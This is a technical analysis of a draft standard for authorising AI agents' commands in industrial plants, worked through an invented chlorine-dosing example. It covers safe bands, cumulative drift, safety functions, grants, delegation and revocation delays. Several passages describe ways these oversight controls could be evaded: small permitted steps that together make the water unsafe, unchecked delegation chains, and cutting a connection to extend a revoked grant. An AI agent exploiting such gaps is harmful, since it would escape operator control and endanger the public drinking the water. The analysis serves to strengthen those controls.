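A series of commands can also do harm even when each command is in its proper class. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute about autonomous weapons, argues that a control that checks each action in isolation cannot detect where the sequence is heading. The same applies to industrial plants, even without an attack. CISA and its partners warn that AI models can lose accuracy as a process diverges from their training data. A model that is slightly wrong every hour could push a setpoint steadily in one direction.

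In the simplest case, a badly written rule would have the enforcement point treat any change of up to 0.1 mg/L as Adjust, whatever the starting value. Twelve such changes would take the setpoint from 1.8 to 3.0 mg/L without a signature. A fixed band prevents this. DOSE-1 could rise to 2.2 mg/L in four steps, but the fifth, to 2.3, would be a State-change. The proposal's wording, a "bounded, pre-authorised safe envelope", suggests a fixed band but does not explicitly exclude a rule that limits only the size of each change.

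Even if each value stays within its fixed band, the combination can be unsafe. Chlorine needs time to kill germs, so engineers judge disinfection by multiplying its concentration by the minutes the water spends in contact with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the works needs a product of at least 30. The water now spends 25 minutes in a contact tank at 1.8 mg/L, for a product of 45, and DOSE-1 may adjust the tank's level to vary the contact time between 18 and 30 minutes.

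| Changes so far | Setpoint (mg/L) | Contact time (minutes) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 25 | 45.0 |
| 3, each lowering the setpoint by 0.1 | 1.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 8, the last five each cutting a minute | 1.5 | 20 | 30.0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 19 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 18 | 27.0 |

The works permits every value in the table, and every change is small, but after the ninth change the water is no longer safely disinfected. An enforcement point that checked all ten envelopes would accept them all.

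Limits on rate help by giving people time. If the setpoint could move by no more than 0.1 mg/L an hour, even the badly written rule would need twelve hours to reach 3.0, and somebody on the next shift might notice. The limit has to apply to the size of the movement. Sharif's sample passport limits only the number of writes, to ten a minute, and at that rate twelve steps of 0.1 would take little more than a minute. (Sharif's gateway would still stop them at the edge of its safe range.)

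A limit on cumulative change addresses the slow drift. The works could let DOSE-1 move the setpoint by at most 0.3 in total from the last value a human approved. Starting from 1.8, DOSE-1 could reach 2.1 alone but would need Okafor's approval for 2.2, even though 2.2 is inside the band. The running total should reset only when a person approves a new reference value. If it reset every midnight and there were no fixed band, the setpoint could reach 3.0 on the fourth day. All agents should share one allowance for the setpoint, or two agents could move it by 0.6 between them.

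None of this catches the contact-time problem, because the fall from 1.8 to 1.5 is exactly the permitted 0.3. Catching it requires a limit on the product, which the plant calculates with the proposed value before accepting it. The controller is a better place for this check than the enforcement point, because contact time also falls when the town uses more water, and the enforcement point would not detect a change that involves no agent command.

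Version 02 has no rule on rate or cumulative change. Das comes a little closer by letting a plant approve a band of values for one set of devices until a stated time. The plant must then evaluate it again, so somebody has to look at where the value has moved. But each write within the band is still checked on its own, so the ten changes in the table would also pass if they happened before the expiry.

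### Why a shutdown must not wait for an identity check

The envelope makes it harder to move the process, but a safety function has to be able to stop it, so Morrison and Whiteside require that no safety function depend on any of the five bindings. They name emergency shutdowns, hardware interlocks, safety-instrumented systems (dedicated safety controllers), and protective relays, which disconnect faulty electrical equipment. Any safety action that the plant would take on its own must remain possible when every network and every directory of names is unreachable.

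Two standards, IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511, grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 means that it fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times the plant needs it. SIL 2 means between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times, and each further level is ten times stricter.

Suppose the shut-off valve at the water works, with its sensor and logic, fails once in 200 demands, which is within SIL 2. Somebody then adds an identity check that the closing signal must pass, and the check refuses one genuine signal in 100 because a key has expired or a clock is wrong. The valve closes only if both parts work, so the probability that it closes is 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.985. The function now fails about once in 67 demands, roughly three times as often as before, which is only SIL 1.

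This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. A flood, a power cut or a network attack can cause the emergency and disable the identity system at once. Morrison and Whiteside's main argument is that an identity check would make the safety function unavailable exactly when the identity infrastructure is failing.

Existing standards support keeping safety functions free of access controls that could block them. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019), the part of IEC 62443 with the technical requirements for systems, warns that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. It adds that ordinary office security measures often can. ISAGCA summarises the resulting design rules: access control must not prevent essential functions, these functions must survive when a firewall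 between zones closes completely, and an attack that floods the network must not stop a safety function from acting. *Terminology in IEC 62443*, an essay by a developer of safety products, explains that an emergency stop has to work without a panicked person typing a password.

IEC 62443 protects more than the envelope proposal's safety exemption does, because its essential functions include ordinary control and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment, as well as safety functions. The envelope is compatible with this protection as long as only agents need one. If the enforcement point refuses everything DOSE-1 sends, the controller still holds the last setpoint and Okafor can still change it from his screen. If the plant sent Okafor's commands through the same check, he could lose control too. However, ISAGCA notes that the standard permits a security measure to affect essential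 functions if a risk assessment supports it, while the proposal's safety exemption has no such exception.

The envelope cannot contribute to a safety integrity level either. It shows who authorised a command but relies on the underlying connection to deliver the value intact. For functions at SIL 2 or above, Morrison and Whiteside consider a single command path insufficient. They recommend confirming the result over an independent channel, for example with a second instrument that measures what the process did. If the two disagree, the plant's safety logic should handle the mismatch. Building that channel is substantial engineering work, which they leave to the safety standards.

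### The dispute over trust levels

Sharif puts identity checks much closer to safety functions. Agents and devices carry a trust level from L0, unverified, to L4, which requires a key bound to hardware. Inputs to a SIL 1 safety function need at least L2. SIL 2 needs L3 and two signatures. SIL 3 needs L4 and verification by two gateways, as do emergency shutdown commands in the oil and gas industry.

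The danger Sharif cites is real. In one worked example, an unknown agent with a self-signed passport tries to open a safety relief valve, which releases pressure before a vessel bursts. The command needs L4 and the agent has L1, so the gateway refuses it and alerts the security team and the plant manager. An impostor who controlled the valve could vent whatever the vessel holds, or might cause an explosion by holding the valve shut during a pressure surge.

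Sharif cites TRITON, malicious software that intruders used in 2017 against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They tried to reprogram the controllers, which were running with a physical key switch set to allow programming. The new code failed a check, and the controllers shut the process down safely. The textbook chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* illustrates the general problem with a chemical reactor. An attacker could block the temperature readings that a safety function needs, or alter its logic so that it takes only some of the necessary actions, and keeping identity checks out of the shutdown path would not prevent either attack.

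Morrison and Whiteside reply that a safety function must be free to act, and free to refuse an unsafe command on its own criteria, whatever anyone's trust level. This seems right for shutdowns, and some details of Sharif's design strengthen the case. For more dangerous equipment, two gateways must both accept a command. If each wrongly refused one genuine shutdown in 100, about two in 100 would fail to get through, so the stricter requirement would make shutdowns less reliable. The checks also take time. Sharif notes that protective relays on power grids need to respond in under a millisecond, but the twelve checks in the boiler example take 1.87 milliseconds. Storing the result of the passport check in advance, as Sharif requires for such relays, would save 0.8 milliseconds, but the remaining checks would still take more than one. Faster hardware might bring the total within the limit, but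 the delay would still have no benefit for the relay.

Sharif plans for failures by requiring a standby gateway to take over within 100 milliseconds and safety-critical systems to have a hardware bypass operated with a physical key. If a passport has expired or been revoked by mistake, a person at the gateway can use a hardware token or a fingerprint to create a temporary L4 passport, valid for up to an hour. These measures would keep many ordinary operations running, but they are poorly suited to a chlorine release at night, when the only person on site would have to reach the gateway first.

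The two designs disagree less than either text suggests. Both would refuse an unknown agent that asked the enforcement point to open the relief valve. The envelope would ordinarily treat that request as a State-change action and block it because it lacks a valid grant and a human signature. The designs differ over whether the valve's own protective action, and the sensor readings it relies on, should have to pass an identity check.

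A plant can get most of what both sides want by wiring the valve to open if either the safety logic or an authorised command calls for it, and to close only if the safety logic permits it. The check then applies to commands from outside and never to the safety logic. It is better still to leave out the command route, so that an agent has no way to reach the valve. According to ISAGCA, the standards already call for grouping safety-related equipment separately from the rest.

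Strict identity checks are appropriate for changing a safety controller's program, which is a different act from letting it trip. After TRITON, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to show an alarm whenever the key switch allows programming, and to remove and secure the key. This is good advice but not sufficient, because *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*, from Dragos, describes defects in the network modules of the controller family that TRITON targeted. An attacker could exploit them even with the switch in its normal position, either to disable the controller or to prepare a later attack on its logic. Sharif is right that safety equipment needs protection from impostors, but the protection belongs on the network and engineering connections, where a false refusal delays maintenance rather than a shutdown.

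### When an agent requests an emergency stop

Version 02 is unclear about whether an emergency stop needs an envelope. Its scope lists "an emergency stop" among the actions that the envelope is for, but under its safety rule, an emergency shutdown is not an agent's control action and must not depend on an envelope. Morrison's version 01 had the safety rule but not the passage on scope, so the conflict arose when version 02 added it in August.

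Suppose the dosing pump at the water works sticks at high speed. The setpoint is 2.0, but the reading is 2.6 and climbing, and the shut-off valve will not close until the reading reaches 4.0 (again an invented figure). DOSE-1 detects the problem first and requests that dosing stop. Under the scope, this is a State-change action that cannot take effect until Okafor signs, but under the safety rule the request needs no envelope.

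The second reading has some support in the text, which defines a safety function by its purpose of bringing the process to a safe state. But under that reading, anyone who could reach the enforcement point could stop the plant by calling the command an emergency stop. Stopping can also be unsafe. Without dosing, germs may survive in the water, and a pipeline valve that closes too quickly can cause a damaging pressure surge.

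It makes more sense to classify actions by where they originate. A stop that an agent requests through the supervisory software is a control action and needs all five bindings. A stop that the safety system starts on its own criteria, or that a person starts with a hardwired button, needs none. This fits the safety rule, which is about actions that the plant "would take autonomously", and it gives the scope's mention of an emergency stop something to refer to. Das draws a similar line, keeping trip logic outside the authority check but requiring supervisory writes to pass it even when the safety system would allow them.

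Under this reading, the agent can detect a problem between 2.6 and 4.0 but cannot act on it alone. Das observes that "most harmful writes never reach a trip setpoint", and the same is probably true of many faults. The works could let DOSE-1 stop the pump without a signature, but this would depart from the proposal, because version 02 requires a signature for every State-change action. The works could also connect DOSE-1 to the safety system as one more source of trip signals. The agent would then be part of a safety function, and the works would have to show that the function is reliable enough. CISA and its partners advise against giving language models that role.

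An alarm is the better choice for most plants. DOSE-1 alerts Okafor, who presses the hardwired stop button or decides that the water needs the chlorine and sends someone to the pump. If alarms go unanswered too often, the works can lower the limit at which the shut-off valve closes, after checking in the hazard analysis what an unnecessary closure would do.

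## Naming the principal and writing the grant

Whether DOSE-1 needs Okafor's signature depends on the risk class, but someone must have taken responsibility beforehand for every change it requests. Even for a change from 1.8 to 2.0 mg/L, the envelope must name a principal and refer to a grant that the principal signed. In Morrison and Whiteside's design, the enforcement point refuses any request that names no principal, except in the Observe class.

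### Principal, approver, shift operator and identity firm

Ana Ruiz is the principal because she signs the grant under which DOSE-1 acts. She doesn't have to be on site when a command arrives, or even know about it. Tom Okafor, the approver, signs for one exact command and isn't responsible for anything else DOSE-1 does that month. The shift operator, whoever is at the screen, may have typed the instruction that led to the command, but the envelope has no field for their name. An outside firm may run the identity service, which keeps the list of names and keys, but the firm has no authority over the chlorine.

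The word "operator" is confusing here. In a control room it means the person at the screen. Morrison and Whiteside also use it for the company that runs the identity and consent systems. Nelson's work in progress, *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (2026), uses it for the company that builds and deploys the agent. A contract that lets "the operator" cancel a grant could mean any of the three.

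The meaning of "principal" also varies. *Agent Principal Binding* (2026), also a work in progress, treats any entity as a security principal if its authority, identity, state or responsibility matters to a security decision. In that paper, an agent may act for an account or another piece of software. The envelope is stricter because a human must ultimately be behind the command.

### A reference without a format

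Morrison and Whiteside want the principal reference to be "a resolvable identity handle, not a bare string". The name "Ana Ruiz" would be a bare string, since anyone can type it and two people may share it. A handle is more like an account number. The enforcement point looks it up and finds a record that contains at least the public key needed to check Ruiz's signature on the grant.

Version 02 cites at least one document that defines the fields for each of the other four bindings, but for the principal reference it only repeats the description. *Consent Settlement* (Morrison, 2026), a work in progress about paying people when software reads their personal data, names those people by handles from a namespace that could serve here, but version 02 does not adopt that namespace. One vendor could therefore use entries in the plant's staff directory and another certificate numbers, and neither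 vendor's equipment could look up the other's principals.

The gap also affects a plant that has lost its outside connections. Version 02 requires the enforcement point to still be able to verify the agent's keys, the approver directory and the log's checkpoint from stored copies. It doesn't list the principal's key, which is needed to check the signature on a grant. The plant should store that key as well.

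The proposal deliberately does not cover how to establish that a key belongs to Ruiz. The works might have her create the key in front of a colleague who knows her. The envelope carries only the result, whatever method the works uses.

Morrison and Whiteside treat the identity firm as a possible adversary, so Ruiz signs the grant instead of the firm. But if the enforcement point gets Ruiz's public key from the firm, the firm could supply a key of its own and sign a false grant with the matching private key, and the check would succeed. The proposal has the plant fix the acceptable issuers' keys in advance for Okafor's approvals, but it has no equivalent rule for grants. The works can also fix Ruiz's key in advance and require two people to replace it, because an impostor could make the same request as a manager who has lost her key.

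### Organisations, shift changes and people who leave

The definition of a principal includes an organisation acting through a human, but the list of formats describes a handle that names the human. The works can satisfy both by recording itself as the responsible party and Ruiz as the person who signed for it. A grant signed automatically with a company key on a server would not qualify, because no human would have acted.

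Ruiz's own authority also has limits. Suppose the board lets the operations manager delegate dosing only to agents that the water-quality engineer has reviewed. Her signature does not show whether the review took place. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* warns that a credential can assert permission for a class of actions without capturing the conditions, purposes or limits of the authority behind it. The envelope has this weakness. An investigator could confirm from it that Ruiz signed, but would need the board's minutes to check whether she was entitled to.

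At the 19:00 shift handover, Okafor goes home and the night supervisor takes over as approver. Ruiz is still the principal, and DOSE-1 keeps working. But if the night supervisor tells DOSE-1 at 3 a.m. to raise the setpoint to 2.1, the record will name Ruiz, who is asleep. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, identifies a general lack of support for agents shared by team members with different permissions. Version 02 doesn't fill that gap.

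The works could instead make each supervisor the principal for their own shift, with grants that expire at handover. The record would then name someone who was on duty. But DOSE-1 would lose its authority if the next supervisor arrived late, so consecutive grants should overlap by perhaps 15 minutes, and each request should refer to exactly one grant.

Departures are harder to handle. If Ruiz resigns on a Friday and the works closes her accounts that afternoon, her grant to DOSE-1 may still have three weeks left, and her signature on it remains valid. Nelson acknowledges the same problem with delegation receipts, which stay cryptographically valid even after a company suspends the signer's account. Nelson recommends short-lived receipts and automatic notices from the staff directory when an account changes.

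Somebody also has to be able to revoke the grant without Ruiz's help. Morrison's version 01 required that the principal be able to revoke the grant at will. Version 02 requires only that the grant be revocable, without specifying by whom. Nelson also allows the company that deploys the agent, or an authority it designates, to revoke a receipt. But revoking a receipt together with everything derived from it requires the original signer's key, which Ruiz may have destroyed or taken with her. It is simpler to name in the grant, from the start, a second person who can revoke it, such as the chief executive.

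A shared control-room login can defeat all of this. If Ruiz's signing key is on a computer where everyone logs in as "control", her signature shows only that somebody in the room agreed to the grant. The enforcement point cannot detect whether Ruiz or someone else signed. She should keep the key on a hardware token that she carries and unlocks with her own PIN. The works can keep the shared login for viewing trends and alarms.

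### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose DOSE-1 works out that the setpoint should be 2.0 and asks FLOW-2, another invented agent that coordinates the pumps, to make the change. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) asks whether the receiving agent then has the sender's authority, its own, or neither. Tallam stresses that this question arises in normal operation, even without an attacker.

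Version 02 has no explicit rule on redelegation, but its other requirements prevent it. A grant must name the authorised agent and carry the principal's signature, so FLOW-2 cannot use DOSE-1's grant, and DOSE-1 cannot write a new one. Ruiz could sign a separate grant for FLOW-2, or FLOW-2 could send its advice back to DOSE-1, which would issue the command itself. The second option avoids another grant, but the record might then omit FLOW-2's part in the decision.

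Nelson does allow chains of delegation. Ruiz signs a root receipt for DOSE-1, and DOSE-1 can create a receipt for FLOW-2 that points back to the root receipt. The new receipt must have a time window that fits inside the root receipt's, repeat all of its prohibitions, and permit strictly fewer actions. If Ruiz had allowed DOSE-1 both to read the analyser and to change the setpoint, DOSE-1 could pass on only one of those permissions.

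Under this rule, if Ruiz permits only one action on one asset, as she should, the receipt cannot support any further delegation because there is nothing smaller to pass on. That may be a good result for a chlorine setpoint, but a plant that wanted chains of delegation would have to give the first agent more authority than it needed.

Nelson recommends a default depth limit of 3. Ruiz's receipt is at depth 0, and the software must refuse to create a receipt at depth 3. Nelson describes this as three hand-offs between agents, but the rule as written permits only two.

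Whoever revokes Ruiz's receipt can choose whether to revoke its descendants too. When FLOW-2 presents its own receipt, the verifier checks the parent's signature, time window and permissions, but Nelson's steps do not include checking whether someone has revoked the parent. If the works cancelled only DOSE-1's receipt, FLOW-2 could go on changing the setpoint, so plants should revoke the whole chain by default.

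A chain gets even more complicated if FLOW-2 belongs to the pump manufacturer and runs on its servers. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a work in progress, that existing token systems assume a single trust domain (roughly, one organisation's systems) and a small number of hand-offs. The works would have to decide whether to trust the manufacturer's account of which agent did what. For a dosing command, there seems little reason for the works to accept that extra dependence when Ruiz can sign a second grant.

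### Tokens, receipts and registers

Engineers have several ways to show that software is acting for a person. The most familiar is OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let one application access another. A login service issues the software a token, a signed and usually short-lived statement of what the software may do.

A token that makes DOSE-1 look exactly like Ruiz amounts to impersonation and has the same drawback as letting DOSE-1 log in under her name. South recommends on-behalf-of tokens, which identify both Ruiz and the software acting for her. These tokens can also list further agents in a chain. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), a work in progress, proposes adding a signed receipt for each step to record which issuer added which agent.

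South considers existing OAuth methods adequate when an agent operates within a single trust domain and its user is present. DOSE-1 operates within a single domain, but it runs all night without its user present. A bigger problem is that the login service signs the token, so the token is evidence only that the service recorded Ruiz's permission. A dishonest or compromised service could record a permission she never gave.

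In a delegation receipt, Ruiz signs the permission herself. Nelson's version also contains a digest of the instructions the agent received from the company deploying it, so later changes to those instructions can be detected. It can also include a measurement of the AI model. Under version 02, if a vendor puts a new model behind DOSE-1 but keeps its name and key, Ruiz's grant remains valid even though she judged a different model. Including the measurement closes this gap, but Ruiz must then sign again after each routine update.

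Nelson's receipts would need some adaptation for a plant. Their replay check rejects a receipt that appears twice in one session. Read literally, that rule would block DOSE-1's second setpoint change under the same permission.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) base an agent's grant on the organisation's own register, a versioned record of who may do what, in which role and within which limits. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, and they designed it for payments. The grant refers to the version in force when it was issued, but the checker consults the current record to decide whether the grant is still valid. If the works removed Ruiz from the register, the next check would fail even if nobody remembered that she had once signed something for DOSE-1.

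| | On-behalf-of token | Delegation receipt | Organisation's register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that Ruiz agreed | A statement signed by the login service | Her own signature | The register's record of her grant |
| After Ruiz leaves | Stops at the next renewal, if the works has closed her account | Works until it expires or someone revokes it | Stops at the next check, if the works has updated the register |
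| Without outside connections | Works until it expires | Works until it expires, but a recent revocation may not arrive | Works only from a local copy, which may be out of date |

Of the three, the receipt is closest to what Morrison and Whiteside want, because the principal signs it, but it is also the weakest when someone changes jobs. The works could combine it with a register kept inside the plant, so the enforcement point checks both that Ruiz signed and that she still holds the post. The register only helps if the personnel office keeps it current, which is more likely if payroll or site access depends on the same list.

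### What a grant must contain

Morrison and Whiteside set six requirements, numbered G1 to G6, and accept any format that meets them. G1 requires the principal's signature. G2 requires the grant to name the asset, the control verb (the kind of action, such as changing a setpoint) and the authorised agent. G3 requires an expiry.

G4 requires the grant to be content-addressed, meaning that its digest serves as its reference number. If Ruiz issues a version with different terms, the digest changes, so a record that quotes the digest identifies exactly the terms in force at the time. G5 requires the grant to be revocable, and the enforcement point must refuse the action if it cannot find out whether the grant has been revoked. G6 requires the enforcement point to be able to compare the grant with the specific action and, when it refuses, to give a reason that identifies the failure. The reason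 matters because an expired grant calls for a message to Ruiz, while a request for the wrong asset calls for an investigation.

Ruiz's grant to DOSE-1 might look like this, with all details invented.

| Field | Content | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ana Ruiz, operations manager, signing for the water works | G1 |
| Agent | DOSE-1, by the identifier under which the works publishes its key | G2 |
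| Asset | The chlorine setpoint on the dosing controller | G2 |
| Verb | Change setpoint | G2 |
| Validity | 06:00 on 1 October to 18:00 on 31 October 2026 | G3 |
| Revocation | By Ruiz or the chief executive; status information no older than 24 hours | G5 |
| Values without approval | 1.5 to 2.2 mg/L | None |
| Values with approval | 1.0 to 3.5 mg/L | None |
| Passing on to other agents | Not permitted | None |
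| Signature | Ruiz's, over all the fields above | G1 |
| Reference | Digest of the complete signed grant | G4 |

G6 has no field of its own because it concerns what the enforcement point can do with the other fields. Three fields go beyond the requirements, including the two that limit the value.

Version 01 required the principal to issue the grant and be able to revoke it, and required the grant to name the asset, name the verb and carry an expiry. It did not require the grant to name the agent, so FLOW-2 could have used a conforming grant meant for DOSE-1. Version 02 closes this gap by adding that requirement.

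Morrison and Whiteside know of two grant formats. They say Schrock's EP-CONSENT-GRANT-v1 meets all six requirements, and they believe it is the first to do so. When its verifier refuses a grant, it returns a separate reason for a problem with the signature, dates, revocation, asset, verb or link to the request. They mention the format's asset, verb and expiry but no field for the agent. Version 02 added that item, so a buyer should test the format by having another agent present DOSE-1's grant.

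The other format comes from Morrison's *Consent Settlement*. Morrison and Whiteside say it fails G2 and needs fields for asset, verb and agent. The format also makes the expiry optional, so a grant could conform to it and still fail G3. Version 01 listed the expiry among the missing pieces, but version 02 seems to have dropped the point by oversight.

### Permission to read about a person and permission to act

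*Consent Settlement* deals with a different kind of permission, in which the subject of a record lets others read it. Suppose a staffing agency's agent wants to check whether Okafor holds a current operator's licence. Okafor signs a grant that lets certain readers see his licence record, and he receives a share of the price if the agency pays for the information. To withdraw permission, he publishes a secret token whose digest is in the grant, and anyone can confirm that the token matches the digest.

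Ruiz's grant concerns the works' setpoint rather than Ruiz herself, and she signs it because her job includes authority over that setpoint. A mistaken grant to DOSE-1 could harm everyone who drinks the water, while disclosing Okafor's record by mistake would mainly harm Okafor. If software treated the two objects as interchangeable, it might accept permission to read a licence as evidence of permission to change a dose.

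This is probably why "consent grant" became "authorisation grant", though version 02 does not explain the renaming. "Consent" suggests that somebody agrees to something done to them or with their data. Ruiz gives an instruction on behalf of her employer, and the town's residents have not consented to anything. The proposal's title and the name of Schrock's format still contain "consent".

Other groups have run into the same problem. In *Grant vs Consent confusion*, a commenter on OpenID's specification for managing grants observes that the text is mostly about grants, while the discussions and use cases are often about consents, and asks whether a consent expires when its grant does. The question matters at the works because, if Ruiz's grant lapses on 31 October, it could mean that she has withdrawn her support for DOSE-1 or that she forgot to renew. The enforcement point should refuse in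 either case, but the people on shift will want to know which it was.

### Why breadth does not count

Morrison and Whiteside require the enforcement point to compare the grant with the specific action. Suppose Ruiz had signed a grant for every setpoint in the chlorination building. The grant would cover DOSE-1's request to set chlorine to 2.0 but not a request to stop the dosing pump, because stopping a pump is not a setpoint change. The broad operator role in ordinary supervisory software would probably allow both.

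The rule also prevents one kind of permission from substituting for another. If the grant doesn't cover the setpoint, Okafor's signature on a request for 3.0 mg/L doesn't authorise the change. In *EP Authorization Receipts*, a work in progress, Schrock (2026) describes an approval receipt as evidence, not authorisation. Okafor's approval of one change also doesn't give DOSE-1 a standing right to make the next.

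But the rule does not require Ruiz to write a narrow grant. Under version 02, the asset may be a single point, a device, a conduit or an entire zone. A grant for the whole zone satisfies G2, although Morrison and Whiteside elsewhere rely on narrow scope to limit what a compromised agent can do. Such a grant would also cover equipment added after Ruiz signed it. If the works installed a fluoride pump in the zone in mid-October, DOSE-1 would gain authority over the pump's setpoint without anyone deciding to grant it. A plant can prevent this by requiring grants to list individual points.

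Verbs raise a similar problem. Version 02 has no standard list of them, and a Modbus message contains only the code for "write" and a register number. The works has to maintain a table that translates a write to one register into "change setpoint" and a write to another into "switch to manual". An error in that table could make a valid grant cover the wrong action, so changes to the table need as much care as changes to the grants.

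### Where to keep the band of 1.5 to 2.2

G2 names the asset, the verb and the agent but no range of values. A grant that meets every requirement can therefore allow DOSE-1 to "change the chlorine setpoint" without specifying how far. Das, by contrast, treats the value as part of what someone has to authorise, along with the tag and the device.

The works could write the band into the grant, as in Ruiz's. Her signature then covers the numbers, and anyone who widens the band needs a new signature. Payment systems already do something similar. Blackburn and colleagues describe agent grants that include limits on each transaction and on the total, and thresholds above which a person must approve.

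Ruiz's grant has two ranges because it must set both a threshold for approval and a limit on authority. DOSE-1 may choose values from 1.5 to 2.2 mg/L on its own, may request values from 1.0 to 3.5 mg/L with approval, and has no authority beyond that. If the grant covered only 1.5 to 2.2 mg/L, the enforcement point would have to refuse a request for 3.0 mg/L even if Okafor approved it.

A field for the band is useful only if the enforcement point can interpret it. CapiscIO's *Delegated Authority Envelopes*, a vendor's specification, has a constraints field that could hold such numbers, but the format leaves their meaning to the system that makes the decision. One system might read "max 2.2" as milligrams per litre, while another might ignore the limit because it does not recognise the label. The safe rule is for the enforcement point to refuse any grant that contains a constraint it cannot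 interpret.

The works could instead keep the band in the enforcement point's table of risk classes. The table already needs the band in some form to separate Adjust requests from State-change requests, and a single table is easier to maintain than numbers scattered across many grants. But Ruiz's signature would not cover the table. If an engineer changed 2.2 to 3.0 there, Ruiz's grant would permit more while its digest stayed the same. The works could prevent this by including a digest of the table in the grant, but it would then need a new grant after every change to the table.

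The controller can also enforce limits on everyone, including an employee who mistypes a value. It has no information about who sent a value or whether Okafor approved it, so a limit of 2.2 there would also block an approved request for 3.0. The controller should enforce the outer limit of 3.5 instead.

The best arrangement for the works is probably to keep the approval band in the grant and the outer limit in both the grant and the controller. The enforcement point would use its own table to classify requests and apply the narrower range if the table and the grant disagreed. This is reasonable for chlorine, even though it means maintaining some numbers twice and sometimes rejecting a harmless request because somebody updated only one copy.

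The enforcement point cannot apply a limit on cumulative change from the grant alone, because the total changes with every command. Suppose DOSE-1 and FLOW-2 share an allowance with 0.1 mg/L remaining. If both request an increase of 0.1 mg/L at the same moment, separate checks could approve both and exceed the allowance. Blackburn and colleagues prevent the equivalent problem in payments by reserving the amount before authorising the transaction. The enforcement point would likewise have to reserve the 0.1 mg/L for one request before considering the other.

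### How long a revoked grant keeps working

Revocation takes effect only when the enforcement point receives notice of it. Morrison and Whiteside require each plant to declare how long that may take and how old its stored information may be, but set no maximum. The number of commands an agent can still issue after revocation is at most its rate limit multiplied by the delay. The table uses ten writes a minute, the limit in Sharif's sample passport.

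| How the enforcement point gets its information | Longest delay | Further writes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every 60 seconds | 1 minute | 10 |
| Checks every 300 seconds | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Receives an update every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 150 |
| Works offline for up to 24 hours | 24 hours | 14,400 |

Nelson recommends the 60-second interval for real-time systems and the 300-second interval for batch systems. A plant may have more than one of these delays. With a working connection, the enforcement point might receive updates every 15 minutes, so DOSE-1 could make up to 150 more writes after Ruiz revoked the grant. If the connection failed just before the revocation, the 24-hour limit would apply instead, so an intruder who had taken over DOSE-1 would have a reason to cut the connection.

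These numbers are upper limits on commands and do not measure harm. If the band holds, 14,400 writes without approval can only move the setpoint between 1.5 and 2.2. One bad write may do as much damage as a thousand, because the controller keeps acting on the last setpoint it received. For a chlorine dose, the hours spent at a poor setting matter more than the number of writes, which matters more for equipment that wears a little with each operation.

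Tallam reports a proof by Parakhin that with time-based revocation, the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the lifetime of its token. Parakhin's alternative limits the number of uses. The works could let DOSE-1 make 20 changes before the enforcement point must obtain fresh information about the grant. After a revocation, DOSE-1 could then make at most 20 more changes, however long that took. During a long outage, though, a DOSE-1 making four changes an hour would use up its allowance in five hours, and Okafor would then have to adjust the setpoint himself.

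That is tolerable at a works with someone on shift but much less so at a remote pumping station. The works might accept 24-hour-old information for changes inside the band but require fresher information for a request of 3.0. Blackburn and colleagues make a similar distinction, using stored status for low-risk payments and a live check for high-risk ones. Okafor's approval would not replace a live check, since he may not know that Ruiz's grant has ended. Nelson's receipts can carry a flag that forbids offline use, which would suit a grant for rare and dangerous actions.

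Someone at the works can also deliver a revocation by hand. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026, work in progress) defines a signed statement that a particular permission is no longer valid, which a checker can verify without a network connection. The chief executive could sign one and have an engineer carry it to the enforcement point on a memory stick. The statement proves that someone revoked the grant, but its absence doesn't prove that the grant is still valid, so the enforcement point still needs a limit on how long it will go without an update.

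People may cause longer delays than the network does. If Ruiz leaves at 17:00 on Friday and nobody thinks of DOSE-1 until 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours pass before anyone revokes the grant. At ten writes a minute, that allows 38,400 writes, and a 60-second check would not prevent any of them. With a 12-hour expiry, the grant would run out by Saturday morning, but Ruiz would have to sign about 60 grants a month and would probably stop reading them. A monthly grant combined with an automatic check against the staff register seems more realistic.

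Revoking a grant does not undo what the agent has already done. If DOSE-1 moved the setpoint to 2.2 a minute before the revocation arrived, the controller will keep dosing to 2.2. Whoever revokes the grant should also tell Okafor, so he can check the setpoint and decide whether to change it back.

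## Obtaining a human's approval of one exact command

Ana Ruiz's grant lets DOSE-1 request a chlorine setpoint up to 3.5 mg/L, but any value above 2.2 mg/L also needs a decision from Tom Okafor, the approver. Morrison and Whiteside call this decision the binding moment.

### Why the grant cannot stand in for the decision

Suppose a water main bursts on 14 October, and soil may have entered the pipe during the repair. At 14:10, DOSE-1 requests 3.0 mg/L of chlorine for a few hours to disinfect the pipe. Whether to agree depends on facts nobody had when Ruiz signed the grant, but which Okafor can find out with two phone calls, such as whether the repair crew has flushed the pipe and whether a dialysis clinic downstream knows that more chlorine is coming.

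Ruiz could have permitted 3.0 mg/L in advance for six hours after any burst main, and a rule she thought through in September might be better than a decision Okafor makes in a hurry. But the rule would depend on evidence that a main had burst. If DOSE-1 took that evidence from a maintenance ticket, a false ticket would unlock the higher dose. Okafor's signature is harder to get because DOSE-1 cannot produce it, whatever text it has read. Morrison and Whiteside consider a State-change action without any human decision the most serious failure their design must prevent.

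Okafor's approval, in turn, carries an expiry, and the enforcement point's record of spent approvals stops anyone from using it twice.

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar division for software agents outside industry. A human signs a standing mandate that covers an agent's routine calls and lists the actions that need fresh approval. To approve one of the listed actions, the human signs a digest of that action alone on their own device. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

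### How Okafor approves 3.0 mg/L

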